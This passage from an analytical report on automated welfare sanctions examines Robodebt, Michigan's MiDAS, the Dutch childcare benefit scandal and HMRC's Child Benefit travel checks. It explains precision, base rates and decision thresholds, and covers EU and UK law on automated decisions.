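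People who wanted to query a debt often had trouble finding anyone to ask. For some periods the letters gave no contact number, and they did not explain how the debt had arisen, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. So many people needed help that the department had to hire many temporary staff, which reduced the savings.

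### What the departments knew

The department had evidence against averaging before it launched the scheme. In 2014 its own analysts compared averaged debts with debts that staff had calculated by hand, and found that just over 95 percent differed. That should have been enough to stop anyone relying on averaging alone, even though the figure does not show how many of the averaged debts were too high or how large the differences were.

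In 2014, lawyers at Social Services, the department responsible for welfare policy, also warned Human Services that debts calculated this way might not be consistent with the legislation. In January 2015, another Social Services official advised strongly against the proposal. Human Services responded by removing the words "averaging" and "smoothing" from the document. The version that went to Cabinet in March 2015 stated that the department would not change how it assessed income or calculated overpayments.

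Later warnings had little more effect. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her managers in early 2016 that staff could not find all the information they needed to investigate a discrepancy properly. She wrote to the head of the department the following January, and the Royal Commission found that the head failed to engage with her concerns. In March 2017 a tribunal ruled in favour of one recipient, finding that averaging did not provide enough evidence for a debt. The department did not appeal, but everyone else in the same position still owed the money. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended that the tribunal's successor publish significant first-level welfare decisions so that others could find and use them.

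The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry in early 2017. Social Services officials first withheld the 2014 advice, then supplied it with a false explanation that Human Services had changed the process to meet the objection. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and both departments kept citing that conclusion to defend the scheme. According to the Attorney-General's Department's summary, the commission believed that the country had thereby lost one of its best chances to end the scheme.

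By July 2017 the responsible minister knew of at least two people who had died by suicide and whose families saw the scheme as a factor, but he did not order a comprehensive review. The scheme ended only after the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, wrote in September 2019 that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law. In November the government conceded a case in the Federal Court and stopped raising debts on averaged income alone, about five years after the first legal warning and almost three years after the public criticism of late 2016.

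In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials, Mark Withnell and Serena Wilson, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services staff while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four people, including Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet and later became prime minister. But the Royal Commission had earlier found that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask an obvious question about the conflicting legal advice.

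### The cost and the refunds

The scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people over four and a half years, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. That is an average of roughly A$4,300 each.

In May 2020 the government promised to repay A$721 million on 470,000 debts. In June 2021 the Federal Court approved a class-action settlement worth about A$1.87 billion, which included A$751 million in repayments and the cancellation of the remaining debts. Most of that total was therefore money that people had already paid or had never owed, and only a small part compensated them for the harm. In 2022 a new government dropped the cases of another 197,000 people whose debts were still under review. Lawyers for the class later announced an appeal for more compensation.

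The scheme also lost money. By September 2019 the department had spent A$606 million on it and recovered A$785 million. After the A$751 million in repayments, the government was about A$570 million worse off, excluding the cost of the court cases and inquiries.

### Michigan: from a discrepancy to a finding of fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to process unemployment claims and determine which claimants had committed fraud. MiDAS looked for discrepancies between claimants' statements to the agency and other records, such as those from employers. A discrepancy triggered a questionnaire. If the claimant did not answer, the system could enter a finding of fraud, and the agency would demand repayment of the benefits plus a 400 percent penalty.

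Someone with US$6,000 in disputed benefits would owe that amount plus a US$24,000 penalty, or US$30,000 in total. In *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016), FOX 17, a local television station that ran a series of reports on the system, describes innocent people with fines in the tens of thousands of dollars.

The process did not assess intent. Fraud ordinarily means deliberate deception, but two records can also disagree because an employer made a typing error or a claimant misunderstood a form. A missing reply doesn't show which of these happened.

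MiDAS, which cost the state US$47 million, also relied on incomplete records. Documents that the *Detroit Free Press* obtained under freedom of information law pointed to a major fault in importing data into the system. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that MiDAS often accused people without all the information it needed for a finding. Some claimants therefore had to explain gaps in the agency's own files.

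### What the 93 percent measures

MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. In December 2016 the state released a review of some of these cases, which found that the system had been wrong in 93 percent of those reviewed, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state was reviewing its own decisions, so it had no obvious motive to exaggerate the failures.

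The 93 percent error rate applies only to cases in which the computer system made the determination (Associated Press, 2017), although people often quote it for everything MiDAS handled. Government Technology reports that at least 20,000 people were falsely accused. If each had one case, the review covered at least 21,500 cases, or about 40 percent of the 53,633. The automated findings had a precision of 7 percent, as the term is used in the Child Benefit example, compared with 54 percent for HMRC's travel matches.

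The agency then turned to about 28,000 more fraud cases from 2013 to 2015. By May 2017 it had reversed 47.5 percent of those it had reviewed that year and confirmed the rest, according to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). If that rate held for all 28,000, the agency would have reversed about 13,300. Adding the 20,000 from the earlier review would give roughly 33,000 wrongful findings, or about two-thirds of the cases in the two reviews, which is still very high but well below 93 percent.

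Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), from a trade news site, reports that the state auditor found in February 2016 that the fraud finding was upheld in only 8 percent of appeals. Innocent people have more reason to appeal, so appeals are not a random sample of cases. But when reviewers later examined cases whether or not anyone had appealed, they found almost the same failure rate, so in this instance the appeals had been a good indication of the wider failure rate.

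Many people had no practical chance to appeal. The auditor also found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified the people it accused, so they could miss the deadline to appeal. Someone who never saw the questionnaire could therefore be classified as a fraudster for not answering it, and then lose the right to appeal if they did not respond to the next letter.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said in autumn 2015 that employees would start to double-check the system's findings. By August 2017 it had finished its review and was refunding more than US$20.8 million, according to its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The agency has since replaced the system, Metro Times reports. The courts later had to decide who should pay for the damage.

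The errors led to a promise of human checks less than two years after the system's launch, but the public did not learn how common the errors were until more than three years after it.

### The Netherlands: officials who shared a suspicion

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit to working parents, who cover part of the childcare bill themselves. From 2012, it treated parents as fraudsters if they had filled in a document incorrectly or paid too little of their share, according to NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020). These parents lost the benefit without learning why.

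The authority used a risk-detection algorithm in its anti-fraud work, but officials were involved in a way that they were not in Michigan. An Associated Press photo caption in ClickOnDetroit's *Dutch committee issues scathing report into benefit system* (2020) attributes the false accusations to government officials who assessed claims. An estimated 26,000 recipients were wrongly classified as deliberate fraudsters.

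Much of the damage came from an "all or nothing" rule, under which a parent who paid slightly less than their required share of childcare costs could lose the whole benefit. Suppose childcare costs €10,000 a year and the benefit covers 90 percent, so the parent receives €9,000 and must pay the other €1,000, but pays only €900. A proportionate rule would set the benefit at 90 percent of the €9,900 the childcare provider received, or €8,910, and the parent would have to repay €90. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the parent would have to repay the full €9,000.

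An official calculating by hand from the complete file would also have reached €9,000.

The risk algorithm and the officials' own suspicions affected who faced this rule. The tax office admitted that it had singled out about 11,000 families for scrutiny because they were dual nationals, according to DutchNews.nl (2021). These errors were correlated, in the sense used in the previous section, because a family with two passports was more likely to be checked, and officials who expected fraud were then more likely to read a late form or a missing receipt as evidence of it. Reinier van Zutphen, the National Ombudsman, told members of parliament that the government used the word fraud for anyone who made a misstep, as NL Times' *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal* (2023) reports.

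The courts let the all-or-nothing rule stand for years. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, kept approving it even after its disastrous consequences were known, according to a parliamentary inquiry described in DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). The court changed course in October 2019 and apologised to parents in 2021. NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024) reports that the inquiry also blamed parliament for passing poor laws and then failing to repair them.

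The Dutch case suggests that involving an official and giving people a right of appeal are not enough to protect them. Dutch parents had both, but the officials applied the rule that was hurting them, and the judges did the same until late 2019.

In December 2020 a committee of the Dutch House of Representatives published *Unprecedented injustice*, and the government promised each affected family at least €30,000. Deciding who qualified was difficult. Officials believed that the tax authority's records of its letters were incomplete, so the government chose to accept the word of parents who said they had not received a letter. In 2026 sources told the newspaper NRC that 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation, and the ministry replied that it could not reach a sound conclusion without reassessing every file (NL Times, 2026).

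Believing the parents was reasonable, since the state had already wronged them by demanding proof, and demanding it again would have repeated the injury. But the dispute shows how much a correction depends on good records. Australia could identify every debt that used averaging and cancel them all. The Dutch authorities could not identify the wronged families in the same way, because part of the fault lay in what officials had believed about them.

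### How much did automation cause?

| | Australia | Michigan | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty assumption | People earn the same in every fortnight | A discrepancy and no reply show fraud | A small mistake shows fraud |
| What was automated | Calculating debts and sending notices | The finding of fraud | Part of the selection of cases |
| Who examined the file | Nobody in the online phase; staff before it | Nobody in the computer-only cases | Tax officials |
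| People affected | More than 400,000 | At least 20,000 | About 26,000, by one estimate |
| How the error came to light | Complaints, press reports and a court case | Appeals, press reports and a state review | Complaints and official inquiries |
| How long it took | Over four years to stop | Two years to promise checks, three to reveal the error rate | About seven years for the top court to change course |

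Australia came close to testing whether the faulty rule would produce unlawful debts without the computer. Staff handled the cases manually from July 2015, and they still relied on averaging. In early 2017 the responsible minister, Alan Tudge, restored some human involvement by requiring a manual step before the department calculated a debt from averaged income. The debts remained unlawful for almost three more years because the formula itself was unlawful.

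Automation greatly increased the number of people Robodebt reached, though it did not make the scheme unlawful. The department had previously investigated 20,000 cases a year, and by late 2016 it was contacting that many in a week. The comparison is imperfect because not every notice led to a debt. At the old pace, tribunal rulings, staff complaints and press reports would have accumulated while far fewer people had been told they owed money.

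Automation and the bad rule also depended on each other financially. The Royal Commission concluded that the government could not have achieved the promised savings without averaging, since the alternative was to use staff time to gather payslips for each case. A rule that needs only one number from the tax office is attractive because a computer can apply it cheaply. A department that had to pay an official to examine every file might never have proposed so many debts.

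The Michigan figures allow a rough comparison within one agency. The computer-only findings were wrong 93 percent of the time. In the later review of 28,000 cases, 47.5 percent of the findings were wrong. Most of those cases probably involved staff, since the agency had already dealt with the computer-only ones. If so, the error rate was about half as high when staff were involved. Staff may not account for the whole difference, because they may have handled cases with stronger evidence. Nearly half of their findings were still wrong, which suggests that they were working from the same bad data and the same low standard of proof.

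The Dutch case shows most clearly that serious harm can occur with little automation. Thousands of families faced ruinous demands for years even though officials examined claims and judges heard appeals. Officials used the algorithm to help decide whom to suspect, but a harsh rule determined how much those people lost.

Political pressure helps to explain why the Australian and Dutch authorities did not stop sooner. In Australia, the commission described a powerful drive for savings and intense pressure on public servants to deliver them. When the 2015 pilot produced bad results, officials drafted a briefing for the head of the department, but Withnell's staff then learned that she would not receive it. In the Netherlands, public anger over a case of benefit fraud by Bulgarians encouraged the tax office to take a harder line, especially against people who were not Dutch. The evidence from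 Michigan concerns the system's data and design more than any pressure on its managers.

A defender of automation could fairly blame these scandals mainly on failures of law and management, which do explain how Robodebt started. It might never have begun if officials had told Cabinet the truth in 2015, whatever computers the department owned. But managers are always under some pressure, and some will be wrong or dishonest. When a scheme needs thousands of officials to carry it out, many people have a chance to notice that the debts make no sense. The online phase of Robodebt removed most of those people, and Taylor's experience suggests that those who remained needed more power to be heard.

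### When silence counts as guilt

When a person did not reply, both Robodebt and MiDAS made a finding against them. This design fault can be corrected without changing anyone's motives.

Human Services knew that averaging would affect most people. In its mid-2015 pilot, which covered 2,600 recipients in two phases, about 60 percent did not respond to the department's attempts to contact them, far more than it had assumed in the budget. Officials later defended averaging as a "last resort" for cases without better information, although at that response rate it would be the normal outcome.

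Silence is evidence of an overpayment only if people who owe money are more likely to stay silent than people who do not. Suppose the department writes to 3,000 people, of whom 1,000 were overpaid, and 60 percent of both the overpaid and the rest ignore the letter. One third of the people who ignore it were overpaid, the same share as among all the recipients.

| | Overpaid and silent | Not overpaid and silent | Total silent |
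|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups equally silent (60 percent) | 600 | 1,200 | 1,800 |
| Overpaid people more silent (80 percent against 50 percent) | 800 | 1,000 | 1,800 |

When both groups are equally likely not to reply, two-thirds of the people who don't reply owe nothing, the same share as among everyone who got a letter, so a missing reply is no evidence of an overpayment. In the second row, a missing reply is some evidence of an overpayment, but more than half of the people who don't reply still owe nothing. The department would see 1,800 missing replies in either case, so it could not tell from the response rate which row applied.

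Innocent people move house, fall ill or cannot find payslips from a job they left five years ago. Robodebt checked income from as far back as the 2010–11 tax year. Some of these problems are more common among people on benefits.

When someone does not reply to its letters, an agency can phone, try a different address, ask the employer for the pay records, or put the case before an official who decides on the available evidence. These options weaken the best argument for acting on silence, which is that people who owed money would otherwise soon learn not to reply. After November 2019 the Australian government said that it would gather evidence such as payslips before raising a debt, which made the department responsible again for proving the debt.

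Whether a claimant's failure to respond justifies a sanction also depends on the sanction. An agency that pays a continuing benefit needs to know that the claimant still qualifies, so after repeated attempts at contact it may have good reason to suspend future payments, provided it can restore them quickly. To demand repayment for past years, the agency needs evidence that it overpaid the claimant. A finding of fraud also requires evidence of intent, which unanswered questionnaires cannot provide, however many there are.

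Agencies also have an incentive to leave this fault in place. An Australian Senate inquiry that began in 2017 observed that the harder it was for people to prove their correct income, the more money the department recovered. A letter that never arrived could therefore add to the reported savings. Counting unanswered letters separately from confirmed debts would prevent this, and a pilot in which 60 percent of people failed to respond would be a reason to fix the letters before sending more.

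## Why an accurate system can still sanction mostly innocent people

Robodebt and MiDAS both relied on bad rules, and 93 percent of the automated MiDAS fraud findings that Michigan reviewed were wrong. But a system with a sound rule and a low error rate can still sanction more innocent people than guilty ones if few of the people it checks have done anything wrong.

Suppose again that an agency pays 1,000,000 recipients, of whom 10,000 break a rule. Its system catches 90 percent of these violators and wrongly flags 2 percent of everyone else.

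| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the rule | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Kept the rule | 19,800 | 970,200 | 990,000 |
| Total | 28,800 | 971,200 | 1,000,000 |

The system classifies 979,200 people correctly, so the agency could truthfully advertise it as 98 percent accurate. Yet only 9,000 of the 28,800 people it flags have broken the rule, a precision of 31 percent. Overall accuracy is a poor guide when violations are this rare, since a system that never flagged anyone would be 99 percent accurate.

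### How precision depends on the base rate

The base rate is the share of violators among everyone the system checks, here 1 percent. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, connects it to precision. Call the base rate b, the share of violators that the system catches d, and the false-positive rate f. Flagged violators then make up d × b of all recipients, and flagged innocent people make up f × (1 − b). Precision is therefore:

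**Precision = (d × b) ÷ [(d × b) + f × (1 − b)]**

For the example agency, d × b is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and f × (1 − b) is 0.02 × 0.99 = 0.0198. Dividing 0.009 by the sum of the two, 0.0288, gives 0.3125. The next table keeps d at 90 percent and varies f and b.

| Base rate | Precision if f = 5% | Precision if f = 2% | Precision if f = 1% | Precision if f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 4% | 8% | 47% |
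| 1% | 15% | 31% | 48% | 90% |
| 5% | 49% | 70% | 83% | 98% |
| 10% | 67% | 83% | 91% | 99% |

Catching more violators hardly improves precision. If the example system caught all 10,000, its precision would rise only to 34 percent. Reducing wrongful flags helps far more, but to reach 90 percent the agency would have to cut them from one in 50 innocent people to one in 1,000.

An agency can also overestimate a system's precision by testing it on a sample with a much higher share of violators than its actual recipients. Suppose it tests the system on 1,000 old files, half of them proven violations. The system would flag 450 violators and 10 innocent people, a precision of 98 percent. On the agency's actual recipients, the same system would have a precision of 31 percent.

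Removing violators also lowers precision in later runs. If the agency removed the 9,000 violators it caught and nobody else broke the rule, the next run would cover 991,000 people, including 1,000 violators. Even if the system found 900 of those violators, it would also flag 19,800 innocent people, and precision would fall to 4 percent.

By Bayes' rule, a flag multiplies the odds of a violation by d ÷ f. In the example system, d ÷ f is 45, so a flag raises the odds from 1:99 to 45:99, a probability of 31 percent. A travel match in HMRC's 2024 pilot was stronger evidence. It raised the odds that a claimant was ineligible from about 1:88 to slightly better than even, a factor of about 100, assuming that the matching missed no ineligible claimants. Even so, 46 percent of the matches were wrong.

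### How sure an agency should be before it acts

Whether 31 percent is good enough depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let C1 be the cost of sanctioning an innocent person, C2 the cost of missing a violation, and p the probability that a particular person broke the rule. If the agency imposes the sanction, the expected cost of a mistake is (1 − p) × C1. If it does nothing, the expected cost is p × C2. The sanction is the better choice when:

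**(1 − p) × C1 < p × C2**

Adding p × C1 to both sides gives C1 < p × (C1 + C2), and therefore:

**p > C1 ÷ (C1 + C2)**

If a wrongful sanction is nine times as bad as a missed violation, the threshold for imposing a sanction is a 90 percent probability of a violation (9 ÷ 10). Only the ratio of the two harms matters, so nobody has to value either one in pounds.

Legal standards of proof fit the same scheme. English civil courts decide on the balance of probabilities, so a claim succeeds if it is more than 50 percent likely to be true. This threshold treats the two mistakes as equally bad, which is reasonable when a mistake makes one private party lose what the other gains. Criminal courts require much stronger proof. William Blackstone, an eighteenth-century English jurist, wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If punishing an innocent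 person is ten times as bad as letting a guilty one escape, the threshold is 10 ÷ 11, or 91 percent, although courts have generally avoided putting a number on proof beyond reasonable doubt. Administrative sanctions vary widely on this scale. A demand to repay a benefit resembles a civil debt, while a finding of fraud with a 400 percent penalty is closer to a conviction.

The formula can also be used to work out how an agency would have to weigh the two kinds of error to justify its policy. If the example agency sanctions everyone its system flags, it sanctions 19,800 innocent people to catch 9,000 violators. On average, that makes sense only if a wrongful sanction is less than about 45% as bad as a missed violation (9,000 ÷ 19,800 ≈ 0.45). Few officials would publicly defend that ratio if the sanction stopped a family's income.

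Strictly, the threshold applies to each person's probability of being a violator. An agency with a learned model could sanction only people who score above 90 percent, provided that at least nine in ten of them are violators. A simple database match gives everyone it matches the same flag, so the agency has to find out in which cases the flag is less reliable.

### The objection that rights have no price

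Under the formula, catching enough violators can outweigh the harm of a wrongful sanction. Someone who takes individual rights seriously may object that an innocent person's income should not be traded for this benefit. The savings go to the public and do not compensate the family that lost the income.

This objection is strongest when the evidence is purely statistical. In a standard puzzle in legal philosophy, 1,000 people watch a rodeo but only 499 of them bought tickets. The organiser picks a spectator at random and sues for the price of a ticket. The chance that this spectator sneaked in is 50.1 percent, which meets the civil standard, but most people feel that the court should not order payment. Raising the number of gatecrashers from 501 to 900 doesn't obviously change that, because the evidence still has nothing to do with what this spectator did. A claimant whose payments stop because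 most people with similar travel records had emigrated has a similar complaint, although the travel record is at least about the claimant's own journeys.

Every procedure sanctions some people wrongly. Criminal courts convict some innocent people despite their high standard of proof, and an agency that refused to risk any mistake could never collect a debt. If an agency doesn't state what ratio of errors it will accept, the programmer's choice of cut-off sets one by default.

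The formula seems most useful as a minimum requirement. A sanction that fails the threshold does more harm than good, even by its defenders' own estimates. Passing the threshold is not enough to justify a sanction, because a person may have a right to hear the accusation and answer it, however likely it is to be true.

### How the travel match misread journeys

In 2025, HMRC suspended Child Benefit payments based on a flag that was wrong more often than right. The National Audit Office explains that the UK does not collect border-control data on people leaving, and that its data on people arriving were not on the systems the Home Office uses for sharing. Absences of 12 weeks therefore had to be inferred from airlines' pre-departure records alone.

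The match could not distinguish an unrecorded return journey from emigration. Claimants who flew out and came home by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel had the same problem as those who crossed the Irish land border. The 12-week cut-off was longer than the usual limit of eight weeks abroad given in Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown*, but the extra time could not help these claimants, because someone with no recorded return appears to stay abroad indefinitely.

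The 2025 rollout also searched five years of journeys, up from 12 months in the pilot. HMRC had not planned this and noticed only after the rollout had begun, because the proportion of claimants matched was about the same as before. Over the longer period, each family had more journeys for which a record could be missing or belong to somebody else. The search also picked up absences from before the child was born. Marks told Parliament in September 2026 that HMRC may extend the search period again to make up for lower savings. This time it plans to exclude absences from before the claim and to avoid investigating people twice for the same risk.

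HMRC received 40,537 matches for the rollout and removed 2,077 of them after basic checks. It suspended 23,794 claimants before it stopped opening new cases at the end of October. If it had also suspended the remaining 14,666, with the same results, about 9,000 more entitled claimants would have lost their payments.

### What happened to the 23,794 claimants

Early figures on the results were misleading. Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* reported that HMRC had resumed payments to 17,048 of the claimants by the end of December 2025. HMRC had found about 1,100 ineligible and had not resolved the rest. HMRC corrected its data in March 2026 after discovering that it had counted cases it had screened but never opened, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), a summary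 of HMRC's letter to Parliament.

| Date of the figures | Entitled | Not entitled | Unresolved | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of December 2025, before correction | 17,048 | About 1,100 | About 5,600 | Civil Service World |
| March 2026 | 13,700 | 9,600 | About 500 | Beyond the Vote |
| April 2026 | 14,156 | 9,010 | 628 | National Audit Office |
| 27 July 2026 | About 14,400 | About 9,300 | About 100 | Marks |

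After the correction, Marks now puts the number of people HMRC had found entitled at 12,800 for the end of December, about 4,200 fewer than HMRC first reported. The National Audit Office counts fewer ineligible claimants than HMRC for the same month, mainly because it treats 507 people who had asked for a reconsideration as unresolved. Its press summary, *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud*, mentions only "over 8000" genuine claimants, apparently because it leaves out the 5,327 whom the late payroll check cleared.

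Based on the July figures, the suspensions had a precision of 39 percent. The true value could be higher, because HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, and some who did so may not have been entitled. It could also be lower. If one in five of the 9,300 were entitled people who never replied, precision would be 31 percent, as in the example agency.

The match was also much less accurate in Northern Ireland than the average suggests. HMRC found 744 of the 826 claimants there entitled, a precision of 10 percent, compared with about 40 percent in the rest of the UK. It has since excluded Northern Ireland claimants who travelled to the Republic of Ireland. It also briefly excluded those who had gone elsewhere, but brought them back into the match because they were ineligible about as often as claimants in the rest of the UK.

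### What HMRC counted before it acted

HMRC had estimated in advance that the checks would affect some entitled people, but less than 1 percent of all Child Benefit recipients. It expected these people to face only a small administrative burden. The percentage was right, since the 14,400 people wrongly suspended were about 0.2 percent of the 6.9 million families. But HMRC could not tell from a share of all recipients that most of the people it suspended would be entitled.

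HMRC looked at precision after the pilot, in which 61 percent of its enquiries found an ineligible claimant. The rate was 50 percent for its other Child Benefit checks and about 40 percent for its tax credit checks, and HMRC took the comparison as support for suspending payments immediately. The comparison shows that the travel match was a good way to choose whom to ask, but not that HMRC should stop paying people before asking them. Even in the pilot, HMRC suspended payments to 1,411 people who were entitled to them.

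Agencies also record their savings more carefully than the harm they cause, which makes the threshold formula easy to misuse. By April 2026 HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, or 22 pence for each claimant it had wrongly suspended. It claimed savings of £60 million, or about £6,500 for each ineligible claimant. With 22 pence as C1 and £6,500 as C2, the threshold falls to about 0.003 percent. About 1 percent of claimants in the pilot were ineligible, which is well above that threshold, so HMRC could have used the formula to justify suspending every claimant.

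Both numbers are wrong for this purpose. HMRC paid compensation only to people who could show financial loss or distress, so 22 pence leaves out most of the harm. The saving is overstated because suspending before asking for evidence saved only about a month of payments, or £117 for a claimant with one child. Given how the cases turned out, suspending immediately was worthwhile only if losing the payments without warning cost an entitled family less than about £76 (£117 × 9,300 ÷ 14,400). A family with savings might lose less than that, but one that has to borrow for the rent or spend several days collecting documents would probably lose more.

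### Flags that start an inquiry and flags that stop a payment

A flag with a precision of 31 percent may justify a letter but not a sanction, because the harm of a false flag (C1) depends on what the agency does next. The harm values in this table are invented, with a missed violation set at 100.

| What the flag triggers | Cost to an innocent person | Threshold | Is 31 percent enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
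| A letter with one question | 5 | 5% | Yes |
| A suspended payment | 300 | 75% | No |
| A finding of fraud with a penalty | 900 | 90% | No |

HMRC restarted its checks in March 2026 with a flag that only opens an inquiry. By 27 July it had opened almost 4,100 new cases and closed about 650. Almost half of the closed cases involved an ineligible claimant, though that share may change as the slower cases close, as it did the year before. Mistaken flags now do much less harm, because entitled claimants who send their evidence within a month keep their payments throughout the inquiry.

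The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* quotes an internal document that gives a reason for suspending payments first, which was that suspensions would have the effect of "prompting customers to contact us". HMRC was right to worry that people wouldn't respond, since few had attended the telephone interviews it offered early in the pilot. However, suspending payments only for people who ignore a first letter puts pressure on them without hurting those who answer it.

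The Department for Work and Pensions, the UK's main benefits department, has adopted a similar principle for a new check on bank accounts, described in its *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive*. Banks must flag accounts that suggest undeclared savings or long stays abroad among people who receive any of three benefits. The department must not decide anyone's entitlement on a flag alone. HMRC could have made the same promise in 2025 and still stopped people's payments, because it suspended them before deciding whether people were entitled. The promise protects claimants' income only if it also covers suspensions.

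An inquiry can itself be a heavy burden. In the 2025 rollout, HMRC asked for up to four kinds of evidence, including a letter from the child's school and a patient summary from a doctor. It has since dropped the school letter and patient summary, kept travel tickets and bank statements, and cut the initial form to 15 questions. Small differences in what an inquiry requires matter when most recipients have done nothing wrong. Replying would take the example agency's 19,800 innocent people a total of 1,650 hours if each needed five minutes, and 54 years if each needed a full day to collect documents.

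## When the law allows a decision without human review

HMRC told the National Audit Office that it made no automated decisions, because staff suspended each Child Benefit payment by hand. The accuracy of that claim is partly a legal question, since many countries restrict automated decisions more tightly than decisions by officials. Lawmakers and judges have to settle when a decision counts as fully automated and which decisions an agency may leave to a computer.

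### When a decision counts as fully automated

In the EU, the main restriction is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). As Rijo explains in *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026), it covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing someone a social benefit has a legal effect. So do fines and debts, because they change what a person owes.

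Most of the difficulty lies in the word "solely". Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities first adopted in 2017, a decision with only nominal human review still falls under Article 22. A literal reading of "solely" would let an agency avoid the article by having an official click a button. The guidelines instead require human involvement to be meaningful, "not a token review". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

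An agency's own figures can help a court judge whether its review is meaningful. In the last section's example, 19,800 of the 28,800 people flagged had done nothing wrong, so officials who examined the cases properly would clear about two-thirds of them. If the officials confirmed 98 percent of the flags, the review would be nominal whatever the staff manual required. But a very precise system would also produce a 98 percent confirmation rate under proper review, so the court would need to know the system's error rate to tell the difference.

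### When a score is the decision

Sometimes one organisation calculates a score and another acts on it, so each can claim that the other made the decision. After a bank refused a loan to someone with a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank decided. The Court of Justice of the EU disagreed in December 2023. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the organisation that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have no protection, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA would not have to.

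The same reasoning could apply to a government. Suppose a national data office scores benefit recipients for fraud risk and a city decides whether to stop their payments. City officials open every file, but they stop the payment in 990 of every 1,000 cases above a certain score and in almost none below it. The data office is then probably making automated decisions and needs legal authority for them. If the officials checked bank records and stopped the payment in only 400 of every 1,000 high-scoring cases, the score would be more like a lead to investigate. The court did not say where the line falls between these two examples.

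HMRC's travel checks worked similarly: the Home Office supplied the match and HMRC suspended the payment. British courts do not have to follow a European judgment given after Brexit, but its reasoning shows why a manual step does not necessarily mean that a decision has had human review. After the payroll check was removed, the staff who opened the enquiries had little evidence besides the match.

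The court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the person affected invokes it. This matters for sanctions because many people never reply to official letters. If Article 22 were only a right to object, an agency could lawfully automate decisions about anyone who did not object.

A temporary measure can also be significant enough to fall under Article 22. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million, and the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* lists Article 22 among the legal grounds. Uber had temporarily suspended drivers it suspected of fraud, such as taking needless detours (Biçer, 2026, *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions*). Uber called the fine disproportionate and said people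 are now involved in such decisions. The case concerned a private company, but a benefits agency that suspends a family's income would struggle to argue that the effect is less serious because the money may be restored.

### The British test

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 in February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". The Act does not define "meaningful", but it requires anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Ministers can also make regulations on whether a particular kind of process, such as batch approval, counts as meaningful human involvement.

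The Act made a larger change to which decisions are allowed. Rijo says the UK has gone in the opposite direction from the EU, since it now permits significant automated decisions with safeguards, unless they use specially protected data such as health or ethnicity. The agency must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for human intervention. It can do all of this after the sanction has taken effect, so the Act does not guarantee human review as this report uses the term.

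The change is smaller for public bodies than for companies. The Data Protection Act 2018 already let public bodies take automated decisions that a law required or authorised, provided they notified the person and reconsidered the decision on request.

### The exception that governments use

Article 22 has three exceptions. A company or agency may automate a significant decision if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it. Agencies that impose sanctions rarely have a contract with the person, and few people would consent to an automated sanction, so these agencies depend on legal authorisation. The authorising law must include suitable safeguards.

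Article 22 of the GDPR is a weaker barrier for governments than it first appears, because a parliament can remove it by passing a law. The Dutch act that implements the GDPR broadly authorises automated decisions that are necessary for a legal obligation or a task in the public interest, unless they are based on profiling. A Dutch agency could rely on this to stop a payment automatically when a required document expires, but it would need another legal basis to stop the payment because a model predicted fraud.

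The European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Its stated aim was to simplify the rules and improve competitiveness without weakening protections, according to the Council of the EU's draft negotiating mandate, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). AK Europa, the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objected in *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026) that the Commission wanted to move away from a general ban. Domínguez de Olazábal argued in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* (2026) that a company could justify automation simply by building its service to depend on it.

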